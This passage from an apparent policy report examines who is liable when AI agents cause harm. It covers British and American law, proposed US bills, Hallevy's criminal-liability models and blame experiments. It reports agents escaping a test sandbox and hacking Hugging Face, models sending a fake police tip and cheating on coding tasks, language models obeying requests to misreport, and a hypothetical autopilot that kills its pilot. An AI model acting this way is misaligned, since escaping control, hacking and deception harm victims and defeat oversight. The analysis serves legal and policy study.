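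Britain has already decided who pays when a car drives itself without needing a driver to watch the road. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. According to Interface, responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Neither Act would have excused McGee, because he had to watch the road and so was still the driver.

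Interface proposes treating AI agents similarly, with five levels of autonomy. The user would be mostly liable at the lower levels and the developer increasingly liable at the higher ones. This is sensible because people should be liable for what they can control. But a car's manufacturer decides whether the car can drive itself, whereas an agent's operator often decides how much the agent may do without approval. If the dental practice could reduce its liability by switching off the approval step, it would have a reason to supervise the agent less. Courts would have to consider who chose the level of autonomy as well as how high it was.

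The insurance part of the British scheme is easier to copy. Mrs Lund would be paid while the practice, the technology company and their insurers argued about who was at fault. The government would have to decide which agents need cover, and that is harder than requiring it for every car on the road.

### The American bills

American courts have started to treat some AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. Several proposals would extend this treatment.

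Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. Operators would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that an operator could ask the court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent. The developer would therefore usually pay first, which is nearly the opposite of the position in England.

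Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senator Cynthia Lummis has instead proposed a bill that would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals use their products. PYMNTS reports that, to qualify, developers would have to publish key information about how the system works.

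The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures. Both, like California's AB 316, bar the defence that the AI acted on its own. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would let a victim recover the full loss from any company whose conduct was a direct enough cause of it. The court would then divide the loss among the companies according to how much each contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model's behaviour, and how close it was to the harm. In the dental case, the technology company knew more about the agent, and the practice was closer to Mrs Lund.

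The same bill would have courts consider whether a human could have stopped the model in time, so a stop button would not be enough if the agent worked too fast for anyone to use it. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions from missing records. These record-keeping rules would probably help Mrs Lund more than any change in the standard of care.

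The second bill covers only catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that the developers of the most powerful models would be strictly liable, while operators and users would be exempt from this liability. A developer could not use its contracts to shift the cost to its customers.

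The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is an argument for strict liability, but existing law mostly requires proof of negligence or a defect. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

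### Would strict liability keep useful agents off the market?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will impose strict liability on AI makers without new legislation, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. He told Axios that negligence law can still lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He also thinks existing law is flexible enough to handle part of the problem, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The two views are compatible, since Calo is predicting how courts will rule and Ohm is recommending legislation.

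The economic case against strict liability is that a designer would pay for all the harm an agent does but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose an agent saves patients £5 million a year by finding them earlier appointments, causes £1 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution, and earns its designer £500,000. Patients are £4 million better off overall. A strictly liable designer would lose £500,000 a year and withdraw the agent, unless clinics paid more for it.

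The opposite mistake is also possible. If the agent caused £6 million of harm, patients would be better off without it, but under a negligence rule, a designer who had taken reasonable care could keep selling it. Which mistake is more likely depends on how much of the benefit designers can charge for and how much harm remains after reasonable care. Nobody has good figures for either, and the figures will surely differ between agents for scheduling, medicine and hacking.

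Tesla told the trial court that letting the verdict stand would "chill innovation", according to Fortune (2025), even though the jury had placed only a third of the fault on the company. Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China. These are reasons to be careful about how far strict liability extends, but they are weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because a company that can't afford to pay for a disaster it may cause is relying on other people to bear the risk. Such a rule would also need compulsory insurance or something like Weil's damages, since a developer without enough assets would otherwise treat most of the loss as somebody else's.

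### Models that anyone can download

The designer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own computers. The designer can't monitor these copies, repair them or switch them off. If the dental practice had hired a local firm to build its agent on such a model, the model's designer might never have learned that the practice existed.

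The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is not liable under it, but a company that releases one as part of its business may be. If the company has no control over the model after release, courts will judge whether the model was defective when it was released. The local firm that built and sold the agent would also be a manufacturer, so Mrs Lund could sue it for a defect in the agent even if the model caused the defect. If that firm had no money and the model's designer was outside the EU, she could try to sue the model's importer, but a model downloaded from a website may not have one.

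Under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, the designer of a powerful open-weight model would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of the model. The institute's product liability bill would excuse the designer when someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, unless the designer should have known that the release would enable that alteration. People routinely retrain open-weight models to remove their safety training, so a designer would struggle to argue that this kind of alteration was unforeseeable.

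Such rules can affect what the designer does only before publication, while it can still test whether the safety training is easy to remove and decide not to publish the model. After that, the designer no longer controls the model. So much would depend on the decision to publish that some designers would probably stop publishing their strongest models. Without such rules, though, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving up control of it.

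## Can anyone be convicted when no human intended the crime?

Under current law, a court usually cannot convict anyone of a crime that requires intent if only an AI agent chose the act. It can convict a person who told an agent to commit the crime, as well as people and companies whose crimes require only recklessness or negligence, such as some kinds of manslaughter. In the United States, the crime of breaking into a computer requires more than recklessness or negligence, so the attack on Hugging Face is very hard to prosecute, even though it is unusually well documented.

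Gabriel Weil has warned that "no one could be liable" when an agent commits what would otherwise be a crime, as Stanciuc reports. This describes much of criminal law well, but in civil law a company can be liable for its own carelessness. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly does this commits a crime in most countries, but if no human knew about the tip, nobody knowingly made a false report.

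### The guilty mind

Most serious crimes require the same person to commit a guilty act and have a guilty mind. When an agent acts on its own initiative, the act is the agent's, and the people behind it may have wanted only to fill a calendar or get a high test score.

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, ranks culpable mental states in four levels. Suppose the manager of Mrs Lund's dental practice gives the agent permission to cancel appointments, and Mrs Lund ends up in hospital.

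- Purpose: he wants her to suffer.
- Knowledge: he only wants a fuller calendar, but he is practically certain that she will come to harm.
- Recklessness: he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to patients like her and goes ahead anyway.
- Negligence: he is unaware of that risk, but overlooking it is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do.

In civil law, a careless manager and a malicious one may owe Mrs Lund the same sum. Criminal law treats them very differently because a conviction condemns the offender and can send him to prison. That is a good reason to consider his state of mind, but doing so leaves prosecutors with little basis for a case when nobody was thinking about the act.

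### The hacking statute, element by element

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its most widely used offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and so obtaining information. A prosecutor who charged OpenAI over Hugging Face could prove most elements of that offence.

| Element | The attack on Hugging Face |
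|---|---|
| A person or company did it | Arguable: the agents are not persons, but OpenAI is, and people can break into computers by means of software |
| The target was a "protected computer" | Yes: this covers practically any computer connected to the internet |
| The access was unauthorised | Yes: Hugging Face had given no permission |
| The access was intentional | No: nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers |
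| The access yielded information | Yes: the agents downloaded private code |

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might. In an earlier example of how that could happen, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm in 1988 that spread much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of computers. He had not chosen the individual computers or wanted them to crash, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required him to intend the unauthorised access, not the damage.

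The Morris case is of limited help to a prosecutor, because Morris designed his worm to gain unauthorised access by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws on strangers' machines. OpenAI, by contrast, told its agents to break into software it had set up for the test, and to use only the intended flaw.

In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly", the word used in the 1984 version of the offence, to "intentionally", because legislators worried that the old wording might catch people who opened somebody else's files by accident. The Senate committee explained in its report on the 1986 act that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective". On that reading, even a company that thought an escape likely would not have intended one.

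The agents' own reasoning can't supply the missing intent. If an employee had called the break-in "arguably unauthorized" in writing and then carried on, a prosecutor could probably convict the employee and, through the employee, the company. But an agent is not a person whose guilty mind the law can attribute to a company, so a prosecutor can't prove a crime by combining what the software wrote with what an engineer did.

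The statute has a separate offence of recklessly causing damage, but that offence also requires intentional access to the computer. It covers someone who deliberately breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it, but not someone whose AI agent breaks in without their intending it. Victims can also sue under the statute, but they generally have to show that someone violated it, and it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

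A user who wants an agent to break into a system can still be convicted. Someone who asks an agent to get into a former partner's email is guilty if it succeeds, and probably guilty of an attempt if it fails. The Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system did not intend the access if he expected the agent to join a waiting list. He would have intended it if the agent had told him it was about to bypass the login and he had clicked "approve".

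In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) treats the assumption that a human intended the break-in as the weak point of hacking law, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Some legal experts described in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. They cite the agents' autonomy and the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

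### Hallevy's three models

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, set out three ways to assign criminal liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and he thought courts could combine them. These three remain the usual starting point.

The simplest approach treats the AI system as an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. In one of Hallevy's examples, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night. The programmer is guilty of arson, and the robot, as a mere tool, is not. This is surely right, but the approach works only because the programmer wanted the fire. It covers acts that someone commanded or deliberately coded. Hallevy considered it unsuitable for a system that decides to commit an offence based on what it has learned.

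When programmers or users did not intend the crime, he proposed asking whether it was a natural and probable consequence of how they had programmed or used the system. His example is an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. The human pilot sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back. The system treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him, perhaps by cutting off his air. The programmers did not intend to kill anyone, but they may be guilty of a negligent killing if reasonable programmers would have foreseen the death.

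Here the programmers can be guilty only if the crime has a negligent version. Homicide often does, but the federal offence of hacking does not. Hallevy would go further when the people behind the system were already planning a crime. If they build a robot to rob a bank and it kills a guard, he would hold them responsible for the killing as though they had intended it. This would not apply to OpenAI, which was testing software and not planning a crime. Many lawyers reject Hallevy's step even for human accomplices. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, holding that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is evidence of intending to help with it but not a substitute for that intention.

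In his most radical model, Hallevy would convict the AI system itself. He defines knowledge as taking in and processing information, and intent as having a goal and acting on it. The Hugging Face agents would satisfy both definitions, but so would a much simpler machine. A burglar alarm processes information about an open window, and nobody thinks it has a mind that could be guilty. Even if a court accepted the definitions, convicting the agent would not show that any human intended the crime, and punishing software achieves little that retraining it would not.

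### Risky agents without intentions

In contrast to Hallevy's direct model, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so any rule that depends on intention risks giving immunity to the people who use them. They propose objective standards instead. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ask whether the program's conduct met a standard of reasonable care. Either way, the duties would fall on the people and companies that design and use the program.

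Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot that invents a bribery conviction arguably does neither. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company behind it took reasonable precautions against such false statements. They also hold that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

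This is a sensible rule for deciding who pays, and it suits trained agents because a court can apply it without finding out what, if anything, they were thinking. It is harder to accept as a basis for prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. The jury had been asked whether a reasonable person would have expected readers to take them as threats. The court held that this wasn't enough to convict when the statute did not specify a mental state, since criminal wrongdoing normally has to be conscious.

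Congress can set a lower standard, as it has for pollution. Under the Clean Water Act, negligently discharging a pollutant can bring up to a year in prison. Ayres and Balkin's approach could therefore work in criminal law, but applying it to hacking would take new legislation. Courts could not do that by reinterpreting "intentionally".

### When recklessness is enough

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He told Tucker that the owner didn't intend what the tiger did but knew what it could do.

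California has convicted two people in a closely comparable case, in which no human intended the killing. In 2001 two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Their keepers, Marjorie Knoller and Robert Noel, had received many warnings about the dogs. Knoller, who was there and could not control them, was eventually convicted of second-degree murder, which required proof that she had consciously disregarded a danger to life. Noel was not in the building, but a jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. It also convicted both of them under a statute on dangerous animals, which applies when a keeper knows an animal's propensities and fails to take ordinary care, and the animal kills someone.

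Companies can be guilty of reckless or negligent killing too. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on one of its old transmission towers broke and started a wildfire that nobody had intended. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and no individual went to prison.

Prosecutors may find it easier to charge the person supervising an autonomous system than the company behind it. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

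Both Knoller's case and the utility's depended on earlier signs of danger, which is why a first known incident matters. Before May 2026, OpenAI's managers could perhaps have said they did not know their agents would try to leave a test environment. They can't say so now, and neither can their competitors. Suppose another company runs a similar test without monitoring next spring, and its agents get out and shut down a hospital's computers. If a patient dies, a prosecutor could charge the managers or the company with manslaughter, arguing that the managers knew of the risk and ignored it.

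If the agents only copy the hospital's files, the earlier incidents help the prosecutor much less. They show that the managers took a known risk of a break-in, but federal hacking law has no offence of recklessly allowing one. A careless company therefore faces prosecution under current law mainly when somebody gets hurt.

English law is similar for deaths and stricter about risk. Suppose the dental agent has cancelled three urgent appointments, the practice's owners have done nothing about it, and Mrs Lund's infection kills her. Even if nobody intended harm, the practice, if it is a company, could be guilty of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers' failings were a substantial part of a gross breach of the duty it owed her. If she survives, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 could still apply in principle, because it makes it an offence for a business to expose the public to risks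 it could reasonably have avoided.

### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to look to its staff for the mental state that a crime requires. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule makes companies easier to convict than they are in most countries, but it still requires an employee who committed a crime.

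Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew large amounts of cash using several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report it. An appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. The same reasoning could matter for AI companies. At OpenAI, some people knew about the agents' message board in May, while the leaders who handled the July outage did not, so the company's combined knowledge was greater than that of any of those leaders.

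However, adding up knowledge does not create the intention that a hacking charge requires. It also puts companies that look for misbehaviour at a disadvantage. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, learns things that a prosecutor can later use against it, while a company that never looks can plead ignorance. Courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it, but a company that just didn't bother to look may escape conviction.

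American food law avoids this problem by not requiring knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but it was enough that he had the authority to prevent the contamination and had failed to do so. He also already knew from problems elsewhere that he could not rely on the system he had set up. He was fined $250. Convicting someone without proving a guilty mind is much easier to defend when the worst outcome is a modest fine.

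### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. This closely resembles California's rule on dangerous animals, except that a developer could be guilty without knowing what its agent could do, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. Roll Call describes the plan as covering "reckless design", which would be harder for prosecutors to prove, so the choice of standard could determine whether an engineer goes to prison for an honest mistake.

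The rule for operators is less clear. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. That version would excuse most careless operators, since few know this in advance, and it attributes recklessness to software. Roll Call's version, in which users would be liable for reckless deployment, is easier to apply and fits the bill's purpose better. It would cover a dental practice that left its agent running after learning that the agent had broken into another clinic's calendar.

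The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. Murphy said executives might face prison. Neither account gives the length of a sentence or the size of a fine. Under the existing act, the maximum prison term for a first offence ranges from one year for the simplest kind of unauthorised access to ten years or more for deliberately causing serious damage.

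The knowledge requirement would rarely protect the developer of a leading model, because every such company tests its models' hacking ability, as OpenAI was doing in July. The verdict would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A jury would have to weigh the sandbox and the instruction to use only the intended flaw against the missing monitor and the decision to restart the tests. A civil court would ask the same question in a negligence case, but a criminal jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. The bill could not apply to the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

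### The hearing of 30 September

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, where he previewed the bill. He said of harmful AI products that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not attend.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit it. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested amending the hacking statute so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury. Strict liability would do more for victims than a prosecution, and courts would not have to establish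 intent.

Joni Ernst and Rick Scott were among the Republicans who worried about competition with China. President Trump preferred a voluntary safety commitment that AI executives had signed the day before and that he called "morally binding". Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews that would apply before an attack.

The argument about China is weaker against this bill than against heavy regulation of AI in general, because the bill would punish developers only for leaving out reasonable safeguards. A better objection is that the threat of prison might discourage companies from investigating and disclosing what their agents have done. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own failures in 2026, and their lawyers might have advised against it if those accounts had been evidence of a crime. A criminal law would work better alongside a duty to report incidents,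 so that a company could not protect itself by staying silent.

The bill remains a proposal, and reports differ on whether it had been introduced by the start of October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, while Roll Call and LaCasse described it as planned. Senators on the Judiciary Committee have supported criminal penalties for what a company's AI does, at least where children are involved. In April they unanimously approved another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, which would penalise companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley’s office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

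## Whom do people blame, and does delegation weaken restraint?

In experiments, people cheat more when they delegate to a machine than when they act themselves, especially when they can give it a goal and let it work out how to cheat. People blame an AI system more than its user for harm if the system clearly chose to do wrong on its own. When a person and a machine share a task and both fail, people usually blame the person more.

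### Cheating without asking for it

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, several of which use a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as ten sixes.

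In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four methods, in which they either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each number | About 75% |
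| A program trained on examples | Chose a set of past reports that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, about 600 people chose between using one of these programs and reporting the rolls themselves. About half used a program, and honesty under each method was almost the same as in the first experiment.

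The 15% is hard to compare with the other figures because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. Somebody who turned it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones, and when they relabelled the dial. People do seem to cheat much more when they only have to set a goal.

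Participants who wanted to cheat by writing rules had to tell the program to report a one as a six. Those who set a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit, and they got false reports without ordering any. Köbis and colleagues think this made it easier for people not to see themselves as dishonest.

Suppose the dental agent had a dial running from "protect existing appointments" to "fill the calendar". A manager who would never type "cancel Mrs Lund" might turn it most of the way up. He would not have ordered anyone's cancellation, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he intended one. But "I never told it to do that" is a poor moral excuse if he chose the setting for its results.

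### Agents that do as they are told

When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die game in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people. In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines in this game, wanting a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human to declare 85%.

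The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A dishonest employer who uses people therefore risks a refusal, which is the safeguard that Shany and Shereshevsky value in soldiers.

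Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, if it came at the end of the user's message. A firm prohibition also worked in Anthropic's reruns.

The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks, with 60 attempts each. GPT-5.5 cheated every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 97% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. This suggests that the 95% figure may be a poor guide to current agents, although the test didn't measure obedience to dishonest requests, because nobody had asked the models to cheat. The dial results depend on human behaviour, so they are more likely to still hold.

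Delegation to humans can weaken restraint too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people could pick someone to decide how much of their money to give away, and tended to pick whoever would give least. In the paper's own study, a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative, so the effect of delegation evidently depends on the task.

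### Who asked for the crime

Most research on blame uses vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and judge. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses several about an AI agent that hacks into bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI system were to blame.

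Blame depended mainly on whether the user had asked for the crime. When the user had told the agent to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money, and the agent chose hacking, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They barely changed in the third version, in which the agent also set its own goal.

Setting only a goal therefore seems to make cheating easier and to reduce the blame for it. The comparison isn't exact, because the user in the story had an innocent goal, whereas someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" may know what will follow. But outsiders often can't tell the two apart.

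Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. The human hacker's blame score was about 94, 20 points higher than the AI's had been for the same decision.

### Wanting to punish a machine

Many people want to punish machines as well as blame them. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,315 Americans about harm done in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans.

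Survey respondents mostly doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or amount to retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. A smaller survey with a representative sample gave similar results. This is some evidence for Danaher's retribution gap, since people wanted to punish something they did not think they could punish effectively.

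Participants did think that machines could learn from their mistakes, but those who thought so were no keener on punishment than the rest. This suggests that participants didn't mean something like "repair" when they said "punish". A later review, *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), called research on the public's desire to punish AI "scant", so the conclusions here depend heavily on this one study.

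### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who were more used to monitoring an aircraft than flying it by hand. One of them raised the nose, which was the wrong response to a stall. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected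 the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish acknowledges that the pilots made a fatal error, but argues that attention to it hid the decisions of the people who had designed and certified the system.

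She sees the same pattern in how people blamed the safety driver after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. Uber's software had disabled the car's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. But people don't always blame the operator. In the case of the Therac-25 radiation machine, they blamed the manufacturer, partly because the staff could not have known that anything was wrong, and partly because investigators had traced the fault before the press took an interest.

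Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments give her idea some support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The machine scored 76 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when it drove alone, and 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising it.

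The size of the effect is uncertain. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two studies, but less than three points higher in the last, which showed realistic news stories to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers. The jury in *Benavides* put most of the fault on the driver, but the punitive damages it awarded against Tesla were not lenient.

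A similar pattern appears in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants learned that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but not which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. They apparently did so because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently, and the effect held even when they imagined being that human.

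These results are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's, in which participants blamed the AI more than a user who had set only a goal. In their story everyone knew the AI had chosen the crime, but at the bank nobody knew who had caused the mistake. An operator who is wrongly suspected therefore has a strong reason to want the agent's logs.

If the dental practice makes its receptionist approve every change to the calendar, and she clicks "approve" 200 times a day, she will be the person closest to the decision when a harmful cancellation gets through. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that human overseers who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI system and its developer, and it warned that restricting their choices could undermine their responsibility. An approval step that leaves the receptionist no time to think would expose her to blame for changes she has little control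 over.

### Does the company escape?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". The experiments only partly support this. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey held a fully autonomous machine more responsible than a supervised one, but they also held its manufacturer more responsible, and only the human supervisor less. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had neglected safety testing, participants rated the user less responsible and the AI about as responsible as before. Greater autonomy seems to reduce the blame on the machine's user or supervisor more than the blame on the company that made it.

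Describing AI in human terms seems to matter even less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people in the United States read several pages about AI. Some read about how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on how participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harm. This is good evidence about the effect of a single reading session, but not about the effect of using an assistant with a name and a voice for months.

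Whom people blame may depend on whether they can see a design choice behind the harm. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, 22 participants blamed the company and 8 blamed the model when a chatbot simulated authority. When a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 11 blamed the company and 13 blamed the model.

A company can also benefit when people are told they cannot blame the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

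Three of these jurors had started with the same figures for a leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%, although the facts had not changed.

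In 73% of the cases where jurors had faulted the AI, the victim or the user took on part of its share of the blame. Some of this happened because everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or the user took on more than a proportional increase. In some American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing, so a small shift could defeat Mrs Lund's whole claim. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't require jurors to add the AI's share to the company's.

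### From what people do to what they should do

The evidence has obvious weaknesses. People who read a vignette know that nobody was hurt, and they spend minutes on a case that might occupy a real jury for weeks. Köbis and colleagues used real money, but nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating at dice, and such cheating is weak evidence of whether people would use a machine to be cruel. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) also used real money, with 149 participants in Germany, and found that how people rewarded someone who had delegated a task depended on whether the agent was human or artificial. Most participants in this research were American, and attitudes to cheating and machines may differ elsewhere.

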